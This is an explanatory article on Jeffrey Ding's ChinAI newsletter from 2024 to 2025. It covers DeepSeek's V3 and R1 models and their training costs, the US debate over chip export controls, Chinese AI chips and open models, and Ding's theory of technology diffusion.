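# The ChinAI Newsletter, 2024 to 2025: DeepSeek, Chinese Language Models and Chinese Views on AI Safety

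## What ChinAI is and how an issue is made

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter about artificial intelligence in China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, started it in 2018 and still writes it. In a typical issue, Ding summarizes one article or report that someone in China has published about AI and links to a translation. Ding calls the schedule "(sometimes) weekly". The issues from 8 January 2024 to 29 December 2025 run from #249 to #340, or 92 issues in 104 weeks. DeepSeek, a previously little-known Chinese AI lab, became famous outside China during those two years.

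Ding came to the subject from AI governance, the study of how institutions should handle the technology. In the newsletter's early years he was a doctoral student at Oxford and a researcher at its Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on long-run risks to humanity. His 2019 conference talk, *Re-deciphering China's AI Dream*, drew mainly on the first seventy or so issues. He then held a fellowship at Stanford before taking the post in Washington.

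Introducing the podcast edition, Ding calls the newsletter's premise a bet. The premise is that, on many questions about Chinese AI, the people who know most are Chinese people who are already writing about it in Chinese. Foreign correspondents and China specialists are useful, but English readers can also read translations of what Chinese engineers, reporters and officials tell each other.

*What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (Ding, 2019) lists an imbalance in translation first among the lessons of the newsletter's opening year. When DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, Chinese outlets translated and analysed the news within a day or two, and they did the same for an op-ed by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. English-speaking readers had no comparable service for Chinese news, so the two sides' knowledge of each other was lopsided.

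Ding still takes stock once a year, but the focus has changed. The seventh-anniversary issue, #304 (17 March 2025), was subtitled "Reflections on U.S. AI Strategy in Trump 2.0" and linked to earlier issues, including one that tracked changes to a Chinese expert draft of an AI law. A year later, in #353 (6 April 2026), Ding returned to the subject of China with eight things learned about its AI ecosystem over the past year. The only earlier issue linked there was #343, on the governance of AI safety and security. By ChinAI's seventh year, then, Ding was also using it to comment on U.S. policy, which matters for how one reads the newsletter because the translations appear alongside Ding's own views.

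### From a Chinese article to an issue

Most of the source material is on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, where companies, newspapers and individuals run public accounts much like blogs. In the podcast notes for one May 2026 issue, Ding linked to nine Chinese articles. Eight were WeChat posts, and the other was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, issue #326, from the late summer of 2025, is a fair sample of the newsletter's sources. Around the Horn is a recurring issue in which Ding previews ten articles from the past week or so instead of translating one. Six of the ten in #326 came from the technology and business press: Leiphone, QbitAI, AItechtalk, Jiqizhixin (twice) and a venture-capital account. Two were reports by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Of the other two, one came from a portal connected to a research centre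 on personal data and one from a studio for long human-interest stories.

The subjects were just as mixed. One article was about a bug that made DeepSeek's newest model insert the character 极 ("extreme") into its output at random. Another drew on twelve interviews with start-up developers, one of whom had tens of thousands of users but fewer than ten paying subscribers. A third reported field tests of facial recognition at tourist sites. The last, which was unrelated to AI, was about an ice factory in a heatwave.

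Readers then vote by email or in the comments, and the winner becomes the next week's translation. Votes from paying subscribers "count a little more", though Ding does not specify how much. The voting in the comments is small and good-humoured. In the comments on Ding's 2026 edition, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, one reader ranked four articles and admitted to a bias, having once taken a course with someone connected to one of them. Only Ding sees the full count, since other votes arrive by email.

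Although the vote is prominent, it decides only about one translation in seven. Between the 19th round in April 2025 and the 26th in 2026, Ding ran an Around the Horn about once every eight issues. Readers always choose from a list that Ding has drawn up, and he chooses the other translations himself. When McKinsey asked how he chose, in an interview near the newsletter's third anniversary, Ding said that he translated pieces he had enjoyed reading that week.

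An ordinary issue has a fixed layout. It opens with a whimsical line ("Greetings from a world where…") and an appeal for subscriptions. The email then summarizes the feature translation and links to the full text in a public Google document. In the summary, Ding spends a paragraph explaining who wrote the piece and why it is worth reading, then gives takeaways or long quoted passages. At the bottom he recommends other reading, usually four links marked "must-read" or "should-read", which need not be about China.

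The Google documents deserve more attention than most readers probably give them, because anyone can use them to check the work. One contains the essay *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* (Anne, 2024), which first ran on the Chinese site of the *Financial Times*. Above the text, Ding gives the author, outlet and date and points to the original, so that a bilingual reader can compare the two. A standard notice describes the translation as "informal and unofficial", credits the original authors, and lets others share excerpts if they cite Ding. Readers can comment on the document.

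All of this is free. Ding describes the funding as a tipping model like that of *The Guardian* or Wikipedia, in which everyone gets the same content and those who pay keep it open for the others and fund fees for guest contributors. Paying subscribers get nothing extra except the slightly heavier vote. The sums look modest. Ding mentioned a lull in paid subscriptions in early 2024, and Reletter's *ChinAI Newsletter* page listed paying subscribers in the hundreds in June 2026, though an aggregator's figure is a rough guide at best. The newsletter has no big sponsor to please and no staff, and nearly everything depends on what one academic reads each week.

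### Issue #308: an editorial against "runaway tech capital"

On 14 April 2025 Ding published an editorial from *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横), an intellectual journal, on how the West had misjudged Chinese AI. It had won the previous week's vote by what Ding said was the largest margin in almost twenty rounds. The editors contrasted DeepSeek's openness with the way American companies build AI.

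A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. After further training, it can answer questions, translate or write code. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek puts its weights online for anyone to download, which makes its models "open-weight". One DeepSeek model of 2026 has 304 billion parameters and comes as a 167-gigabyte file, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A hospital or factory with powerful enough servers can run such a model in its own building, modify it, and send no data to the developer. Ding and the Chinese editors both call this "open source", though that term usually means releasing more than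 the weights, for instance the training code.

Marianne Lu, a technology and security policy fellow at the American research organisation RAND, translated the editorial and wrote the takeaways. According to her summary in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, the editors argue that "monopolistic tech capital" in the United States has long dominated AI. They accuse its owners, naming the investor Peter Thiel, of playing up rivalry with China because the rivalry makes them important. The editors say these owners have used the rivalry to press for controls on technology exports to China and for deregulation at home, and have rushed AI into use with little thought for anyone's welfare.

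The editors say DeepSeek broke this pattern. It got impressive results with relatively modest resources, showing that progress is not limited to the companies with the most capital. Its open models were cheap to install locally and spread quickly into education, healthcare and manufacturing, while easing worries about privacy. DeepSeek also forced the big companies to rethink a strategy built on intellectual property and money.

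The editors then turn to society at large. They worry about how automation affects work, ethics and the ties between people, and they blame the profit motive for online violence, democratic decline in the West and a possible new Luddite revolt. But they advise against pessimism, because "collective action under socialism" can protect social institutions and everyday life. They end with OpenAI, which had lobbied Washington in March 2025 for "democratic AI" and for a ban on "authoritarian AI" from China. They think readers can already see which side runaway capital has captured.

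Ding warned in his context paragraph that the piece "makes some overly crude comparisons", and he pointed to an earlier issue, #292, on how Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy. He said it was still worth reading because the journal is an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals, and it helps to know how they see things. He did not list the crude comparisons, but an obvious one is that the editors present DeepSeek as an alternative to capital, although it belongs to a hedge fund. "Liberal" is also a slightly odd label for an editorial that puts its hopes in socialism.

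Anyone who cites #308 therefore has to distinguish whose views are whose. The editors praise DeepSeek, Lu wrote the summary, which Ding lightly edited, and the doubts are Ding's. The readers who voted for the piece had seen only a preview and were expressing curiosity. The issue is useful as evidence only of how the editors of a prominent Chinese journal were framing AI competition in the spring of 2025. The editorial is weak evidence on whether DeepSeek was cheap to build or had spread through Chinese hospitals and factories.

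### Limits of the method

Translations of this kind show what people in China are writing, including detail that English outlets would leave out. They are less useful for judging how common a view is, because Ding picks articles that interest him, which suits a newsletter but doesn't produce a representative sample.

Ding's own theories also influence what he chooses to translate. Ding (2026), in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*, opened with his long-held thesis that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning trouble getting AI into wide use across its economy. He then made fun of the kind of man he meets at talks who always objects that China leads in robots, and dedicated the issue to him. The issue translates a critical investigation of the hype around Chinese robotics start-ups from the business outlet *LatePost*. The investigation may well be right, but Ding chose it because it supported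 his side of an argument, and someone who read only that issue would not see the best Chinese article on the other side. He is open about this, and the vote can also go against his preferences, as in #308, when it favoured a text he found crude.

ChinAI's mix of sources has shifted over time. Ding's fourth-anniversary issue, *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*, listed a government-style white paper on computing power among the year's four favourites, along with a collection of memes about AI failures. In spring 2025, Ding wrote in *New-type AI Storage Research Report* that the newsletter "used to be built on" white papers and research reports, but that he had not covered one in depth for fourteen months. During that gap, which includes much of 2024 and the weeks when DeepSeek became world news, ChinAI relied heavily on trade journalists, who are quick, well connected in the industry and fond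 of a good story about a company.

Ding is modest about his translations. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, he compared them to the soup noodles at a hole-in-the-wall shop that locals swear by, as opposed to three-star cooking. The essay he presented there shows how a stock phrase can be misread. In an online argument over whether growing up with two languages delays children's speech, someone cited an English abstract that found "limited evidence" of a delay, taking this to mean that some evidence existed. In academic English, the phrase means that the evidence is too thin to support the conclusion, but Google Translate and ChatGPT made the same mistake. Chinese policy documents also have stock phrases, and an informal translation can reverse the meaning of one while still reading smoothly. When an argument depends on a single word, the linked original is the better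 source to cite.

Censorship is harder to correct for, since it acts before Ding sees anything. Jiang Xue, a journalist who once ran the commentary department of a licensed Chinese outlet, recalled in China Media Project's *Tian Jian* that even in the freer years before 2013 "censorship was always in mind" and writers had to consider whether a piece could appear. ChinAI's sources face the same pressure, but they can still publish some criticism of firms and local practices. Ding has found Chinese articles on failing start-ups, the risks of facial recognition and, in #357, cameras that monitor university lecturers as they teach. If the translations contain little criticism of the national leadership's AI policy, though, that does not mean Chinese experts have none.

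### Readers

ChinAI had 10,000 readers by its fourth anniversary. Many of the readers who can be identified work on AI policy or AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. A McKinsey interviewer called the newsletter influential, and Ding wrote in *New-type AI Storage Research Report (Part 2)* that he was pleased to see how many newsletters on China and on AI recommend it.

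ChinAI has close ties to the AI safety field, and they run in both directions. The China & Global Priorities Group compiles a long reading list on China, AI safety and policy, which Ding marked as a must-read when it first came out in early 2024. The August 2025 update, *China x AI Reference List* (2025), thanks Ding for feedback. It also cautions readers about machine translation and about treating China as a single actor, which is good advice for reading ChinAI too. These links are evidence of ChinAI's standing among specialists, but they don't show whether officials in Washington read the newsletter or act on it.

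Some readers have published translations themselves. On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, *The Realities of AI Start-ups in 2025* is a full English version of the developer interviews that Ding previewed in #326. Other translations on the forum also started from an Around the Horn list.

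## Competition among Chinese language models and the arrival of DeepSeek

At the start of 2024, ChinAI's coverage of Chinese AI focused on underused computing capacity. In *China's idle AI computing centers* (#249, 8 January), Ding translated an article by the trade outlet AItechtalk on high idling rates in the country's new computing centres. The same article also seems to appear in Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*. The Chinese reporters complained that builders had "blindly advanced" and overestimated demand, leaving servers idle and some centres closed. China had planned 50 such centres by 2025, and by one estimate 70 were already under construction.

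Nine months later, the glut was still in the news. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited a finding by the State Information Centre, a government research body, that privately held servers were using less than 5% of their processor capacity. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers the CPUs in ordinary servers, and AI runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). But it fits the general picture that China had 26% of the world's computing power, by CAICT's count, and not enough customers for it.

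Chinese model makers competed for customers by cutting prices. DeepSeek started the price war in May 2024, when it offered its V2 model at one yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input. A token is a word or piece of a word. Within weeks ByteDance was charging 0.8 yuan, Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu was giving two models away. Low prices at home probably made foreign markets more attractive, and by the autumn Ding was covering the companies' move abroad in #285, "Chinese LLMs go global" (14 October).

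### Open models before DeepSeek's fame

Alibaba was the first Chinese company whose open models ChinAI covered in depth. *Alibaba Qwen2.5, the world's No. 1 open source model?* (#284, 7 October 2024) summarized an AItechtalk article by Jin Zhang, who drew on test scores and use to explain why developers liked the Qwen series. The largest Qwen2.5 model beat the largest version of Llama, Meta's open model, on eight of 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the best open model from the French company Mistral on 11. Alibaba called it the strongest open model in the world, a generous claim, since it did not beat Llama on the other six benchmarks.

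Alibaba's Qwen model scored slightly better than the Llama model despite being less than a fifth as big, with 72 billion parameters to Llama's 405 billion. Ding called the difference in size "an order of magnitude", which overstates it. A small company could afford to run the Qwen model but probably not the Llama model. Alibaba also released six smaller versions, including one with three billion parameters that could be compressed to about two gigabytes, small enough for a phone.

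The usage figures are stronger evidence than benchmarks, which are easy to pick selectively. AItechtalk counted more than 50,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that developers around the world had made by adapting Alibaba's Qwen, compared with about 70,000 for Llama. Those developers had no reason to favor Alibaba. Many of the Qwen variants may be trivial and unused, but so may many of Llama's.

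On 9 December Ding published #291, about a benchmark report whose main finding was that Chinese open models led foreign ones and were closing in on the best closed models. Regular readers therefore knew before Christmas that Chinese labs were competitive. DeepSeek was only one of several names, listed in #284 with Zhipu, Baichuan and Alibaba.

### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model with 671 billion parameters, on 26 December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts. It saves a great deal of computation by using only a few of these parts, with 37 billion parameters in all, for each token. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with a second stage of training. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, let it write out long chains of working, and rewarded correct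 answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of "reasoning" model four months earlier with o1. According to *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025), R1 was the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anyone could download R1, and users could read its working, which OpenAI hid in o1.

Ding's issue that day happened to be #296, "DeepSeek goes left, ModelBest goes right", based on another AItechtalk article. Both firms were known for efficiency. DeepSeek built large models with limited hardware, while ModelBest made small ones that run on phones and other devices.

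DeepSeek drew wider attention a week later, when its app climbed the app-store charts and, on 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts both events. Ding's issue for 27 January was an Around the Horn. The podcast notes link to nine Chinese articles, none with DeepSeek in its title, on subjects such as fake news in family chat groups and scam compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border.

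Investors were reacting largely to a cost figure in DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek calculated it by adding up the hours each chip had worked and multiplying the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
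| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which puts the full training run at about 57 days. Outside researchers found this credible. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm which chips the company had used, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s.

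People misleadingly compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American labs. DeepSeek cautioned in its own report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and treats the chips as rented. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, detailed the omissions for Congress in 2025. The figure also excludes the extra training for R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000.

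In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. That works out to $20,000 a chip, so the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. This is seven times the widely quoted figure for training the model, which did not include buying the chips.

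Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than one should have expected. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year earlier. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling fourfold each year, and he put V3 about a factor of two behind the American models. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet, or $5 million if Sonnet cost $40 million.

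This is a useful correction, but it depends mostly on the fourfold rate, which is a competitor's guess. The only published estimate in the essay, from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, is 1.68 times a year, for improvements in algorithms alone. At that rate V3 should have cost about $12 million, and DeepSeek's engineers trained it for about half that. Amodei credited them with "genuine and impressive innovations". They had found ways to reduce the memory the model needs to keep track of a conversation and to push the mixture-of-experts design further than before.

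### The argument over export controls

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet a Chinese lab had equaled or nearly equaled the leading American ones. Within days, people in Washington drew opposite conclusions from this.

On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued against the controls. It said that Chinese engineers who couldn't get enough chips had learned to do more with fewer, so the policy might be speeding up the progress it was meant to slow. It also said that American chipmakers were losing sales.

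Amodei rejected the premise that scarcity had been the main thing driving DeepSeek's engineers to innovate, because he didn't think the company had been much shorter of chips than American labs. He also said cheaper training wouldn't reduce the need for chips, since labs would spend the savings on training better models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Export controls had never been likely to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, he argued, but they could block millions, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. If the controls held at that scale, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

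RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), first published in The Wire China on 5 February, came to a similar conclusion by looking at loopholes. The rules of October 2022 set limits that Nvidia could design around, and it did so with the H800. This chip computes as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best at the time, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Washington did not ban the H800 until October 2023, after Chinese firms had been able to buy it for about seven months. RAND also pointed to smuggling. On this view, DeepSeek succeeded because of gaps in the controls, and the remedy was to close them.

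Ding's contribution, #298, "A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls", appeared on 3 February 2025, between the Brookings and RAND pieces.

Most of this disagreement is about what the controls were for. If the aim was to stop China from building a good model in 2024, V3 counts strongly against them. But V3 is very little evidence about whether controls can stop a Chinese lab from assembling a million chips in 2027, which was Amodei's question. CSIS took a more modest position than either side in its March 2025 report. It argued that the controls could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts, and only if large-scale smuggling were prevented and Huawei were kept from producing a workable substitute for Nvidia's chips.

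### What the issues on chips add

The Chinese reporting in ChinAI on Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers was less confident than American commentary. Ding published #295, "A cruel reality for Chinese AI chip companies", a week before R1 came out. Issue #303, published on 10 March 2025, covered whether Chinese chips could run DeepSeek. Its feature translation, *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"*, reported that some chips had no clear prospect of supporting the full-parameter version.

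The qualification "full-parameter" is important because DeepSeek had released R1 along with several much smaller "distilled" models, which it had trained to imitate R1's answers. A chip company could get one of these running and truthfully announce that its product supported DeepSeek, without showing that it could run the full model. The full model has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek stores most of them in an eight-bit format, one byte each, so they take up about 671 gigabytes. On chips that can't calculate in that format, each parameter may need two bytes, which would raise the total to 1.3 terabytes and double the number of chips needed to hold the model. Even Huawei's later Ascend 910C lacks built-in support for the format, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

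ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* (#305, 24 March 2025) translated a QbitAI report on a rush for Nvidia's H20, a chip that American rules still allowed and that Chinese companies had previously neglected. Tencent alone had ordered between 100,000 and 200,000. The report put the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's, but the H20 has plenty of fast memory, which made it a good buy once so many companies wanted to run DeepSeek. Running a finished model, or "inference", puts different demands on a chip than training does, since the machine has to fetch billions of parameters from memory for every token it produces.

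The reporters relied heavily on one interview, with Yao Xin, who runs PPIO. Yao predicted that Nvidia's monopoly would fade in the age of inference, and mentioned a test by DeepSeek researchers in which the 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance. PPIO rents out computing power from more than 3,900 sites across China, so Yao gains if customers believe that inference doesn't need giant data centres. Ding told readers to keep this interest in mind, and noted that such performance comparisons often don't specify which version of DeepSeek was running.

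The orders are better evidence than the forecast. They suggest that Nvidia's investors were wrong in January to expect demand to fall, since a cheap, good model increased Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips. They also support Amodei's case for banning the H20. And they make the glut of 2024 easier to understand. China could have idle computing centres and a chip shortage at once because much of the idle capacity was the wrong kind. In early 2026, ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* (#348) still described the industry's 2025 with the words "frenzy" and "growing pains".

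The Chinese government then began steering companies away from the H20 and towards domestic chips that were, according to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, "neither as good nor as plentiful". By June 2026, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Washington had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities would not let them buy the chips. Opponents of the controls had long warned that they would push China to build its own supply. This looks much like what they predicted, though Beijing might have made the same choice even without the controls.

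It is still unclear whether the bet will pay off. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the 910C at about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's B200, compared with a tenfold gap in 2018. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, and a group that included Huawei later reported further training (post-training) of the largest, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on at least 1,000 Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* treats this as evidence that Chinese chips can now handle training work, in sharp contrast to the "no end in sight" of #303, but post-training takes much less computing than the main training run. In a leaked transcript that Tech Buzz China discusses, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips and considered them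 equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's, far below the millions Amodei had been talking about.

### Ding against Anthropic, May 2026

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published "2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership", which updated Amodei's argument. The United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and shapes the rules for AI in one scenario, while in the other China keeps pace with the United States and authoritarian governments benefit. Anthropic recommended enforcing the chip controls more strictly. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

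Ding was harsher. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (#360, 26 May), he compared the company to a church and examined seven of its assumptions. He first noted that Amodei's 2025 essay had forecast powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date was now 2028. He quoted his earlier rebuttal of that essay, which likened such forecasts to Bruno Caboclo, a basketball prospect whom a commentator once described as "two years away from being two years away".

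Export controls give the United States an advantage now, but their drawbacks, such as an independent Chinese chip industry and supply chains that future controls can't reach, build up over years. If AI transforms national power by 2028, the early advantage may be decisive and the drawbacks may hardly matter. If the transformation takes a decade or more, the drawbacks will have time to matter. Ding expects the longer period because of the work on diffusion in his book.

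He also denied that the world divides into an American AI system and a Chinese one. Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and had earlier offered a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. He thought it odd for Anthropic to complain that Chinese labs copy American models by training on their answers, since Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. He also questioned whether a large American lead makes AI safer, since tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. He said this might be an acceptable tradeoff, but that Anthropic should have acknowledged it.

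One commenter on the issue, who admired Ding's book, thought he had passed too quickly over the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Ding's treatment of this possibility is the weakest part of #360. He gives it one paragraph, based on an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had software written entirely by AI and spent their Fridays cleaning up its output. The experiment shows that organisations need time to adapt, but not how fast the models will improve, and they have improved very quickly since May. At the end of 2026, Amodei's forecast of capabilities looks better than Ding's joke suggested. Ding's case is stronger on how soon those capabilities will change the balance between countries.

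### Chinese open models since R1

R1 changed what other Chinese companies did. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how labs such as Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax responded to it. In #305, Ding still used the nickname "Six Little Dragons" for China's leading AI start-ups. Later that spring, #313 covered five leading model companies.

Meinhardt and Nong (2025) wrote in *Beyond DeepSeek* that by December 2025 Chinese open-weight models had caught up with their foreign counterparts or pulled ahead. They doubted that all the companies would find a way to make money from models they give away, and saw no guarantee that government support would last. Chip shortages have also persisted. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) described an industry that was working around these shortages, partly by using open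 models.

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest closed models, which are American. The headline of #291 included both points in December 2024, though the "closing in" has been slow.

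## The diffusion argument and how far DeepSeek spread in China

Ding thinks the gap between the best Chinese and American models matters less than how widely each country uses its models. The argument comes from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which he introduced to ChinAI readers in #278, on 19 August 2024. Most of the book uses older technologies, such as iron, machine tools and computers, to explain why one country's economy overtakes another's. Ding then applies this explanation to AI.

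### Two accounts of how countries rise

The usual account, which scholars call leading-sector theory, is that a country rises by dominating the new industries of its time. Ding told The Wire China that in this theory a country is almost like a company with a hit product. For a short time it can sell the product around the world at monopoly prices and invest the profits at home. Then other countries learn to make the product and the advantage disappears.

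Ding starts instead from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and find uses in almost every industry. Their benefits come slowly because each industry first has to change its equipment and habits. Lighting was an early use of electricity, but the biggest productivity gains came much later, when factories electrified. By that stage, who has spread the technology furthest matters more than who made the original breakthrough.

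| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the advantage comes | Early, before rivals copy the product | Often decades later, after other industries have adapted |
| Stage that matters most | Innovation, the first practical use | Diffusion, the spread to other users |
| Where growth happens | A few new industries | Most of the economy |

Spreading a technology this widely takes many competent engineers, few of whom need to be brilliant. One of Ding's examples is Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong, became an expert in automation, and runs a warehouse for a logistics firm that Alibaba controls. Ding thinks a country's prospects depend more on how many people like Yuan it has than on its few star researchers.

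The book's best illustration is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. By the usual account, Germany should have been more likely to do so. German chemists made many of the important discoveries of the time, and German companies turned them into a new industry. The United States was far behind in science.

American manufacturers did well with a less glamorous technology, the machine tool, which cuts and shapes metal or wood precisely. When craftsmen fitted each rifle by hand, no two were quite alike, so if a part broke, the owner had to find another craftsman to repair it or buy a new rifle. Machine tools let factories make identical parts, so the owner could buy a spare. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles adopted the same methods.

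Ding says that American companies adopted machines more eagerly and in more industries than European companies did, not that American machines were better. He thinks they could do this because American colleges and technical institutes had trained many mechanical engineers, who took similar methods from one industry to the next. Even in chemistry, Americans gained by using basic processes across many industries, while Germany's discoveries did not make its whole economy the most productive.

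His other two cases follow the same pattern. Britain led the first industrial revolution because cheap iron allowed many trades to mechanise, helped by institutes that taught mechanics at night. Leading-sector theory fails most clearly in the case of Japan. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake them by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese companies did win those markets, but Japan trained too few software engineers, other Japanese businesses were slow to adopt computers, and the country never caught up with the United States.

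### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding thinks China is better at innovation than at diffusion. He made the case in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024, first published online in 2023) by sorting the indicators that global indexes use to rank countries in science and technology into two groups. The innovation group included the reputation of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group included the strength of links between universities and industry. China ranked around tenth in the world on innovation, but its average rank on diffusion was in the forties.

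In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), Ding also reported that China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, and that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software and smart sensors. He counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference.

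Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of indicators. A country of 1.4 billion people is likely to have three excellent universities whatever the rest are like, so "top three" measures overstate its overall strength. Size can't explain the whole gap, though, since the United States is also large and has much stronger links between its universities and industry.

Ding told The Wire China that richer countries tend to adopt new technology faster, and China's income per head puts it well below fortieth in the world. A diffusion rank in the forties is therefore arguably better than its income would predict. The word "deficit" makes that rank sound more like a national failing than it is, though this doesn't refute Ding's argument, which is about whether China can overtake the United States.

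In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Ding (2023) also accepted that measures of innovation may suit other questions, such as how science adds to a country's prestige. He accepts, too, that China spreads some technologies very quickly. The state can order high-speed railways and absorb the losses, and cheap consumer apps such as mobile payments benefit from a huge population. Business software is harder to spread, because a company will buy it only if it expects to profit.

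### What reviewers said

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers liked the book's shift of attention from invention to use but had doubts about its implications.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thought the theory explained the past well but offered little help with the present. He argued that nobody can be sure which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that politicians have little reason to work for the benefits if they take decades to arrive. Ding had already partly answered the first point in his Wire China interview. He said that inventors in many fields cite AI patents and employers in many industries advertise for people who know AI, which is less true of biotechnology or blockchain. That is reasonable evidence, and AI looks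 more general-purpose now than it did then.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, raised a more serious problem. They wanted Ding to specify which training systems work before looking at the results. Otherwise, one can call a country's training good because its technology spread, and then credit the spread to the good training. Ding conceded that he had not done this. He replied that the form of training has changed over time, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but its function has always been to broaden engineering skills. He suggested that decentralised systems might do this better and left the question to later research, which doesn't help anyone making a forecast about China now.

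Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies by replacing workers quickly and driving its own spread. This may be the most important question for Ding's theory, because if AI can do much of an average engineer's work, a shortage of average engineers will hold a country back less than it did in 1900.

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, argued that Japan had been too small to catch up with the United States. China has four times the American population, so it can match the American economy with a quarter of the output per head. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, and its income per head was 85% of the American level. China's economy is now about 65% as large as America's, but its output per head is only about 16% of the American level. Kang's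 arithmetic is still right about total size.

### The all-in-one machines

DeepSeek gave Ding a chance to test his ideas on a current case. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* described a nationwide push to use its models "everywhere from hospitals to local governments". A Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* (#321, 28 July 2025), Ding asked how these governments had actually deployed it.

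His answer was the all-in-one machine, a server that comes with a language model installed and runs in the buyer's building. According to Ding, one reason for selling DeepSeek this way is that Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, partly because piracy was so common in the 2000s, and a machine is at least something they can see.

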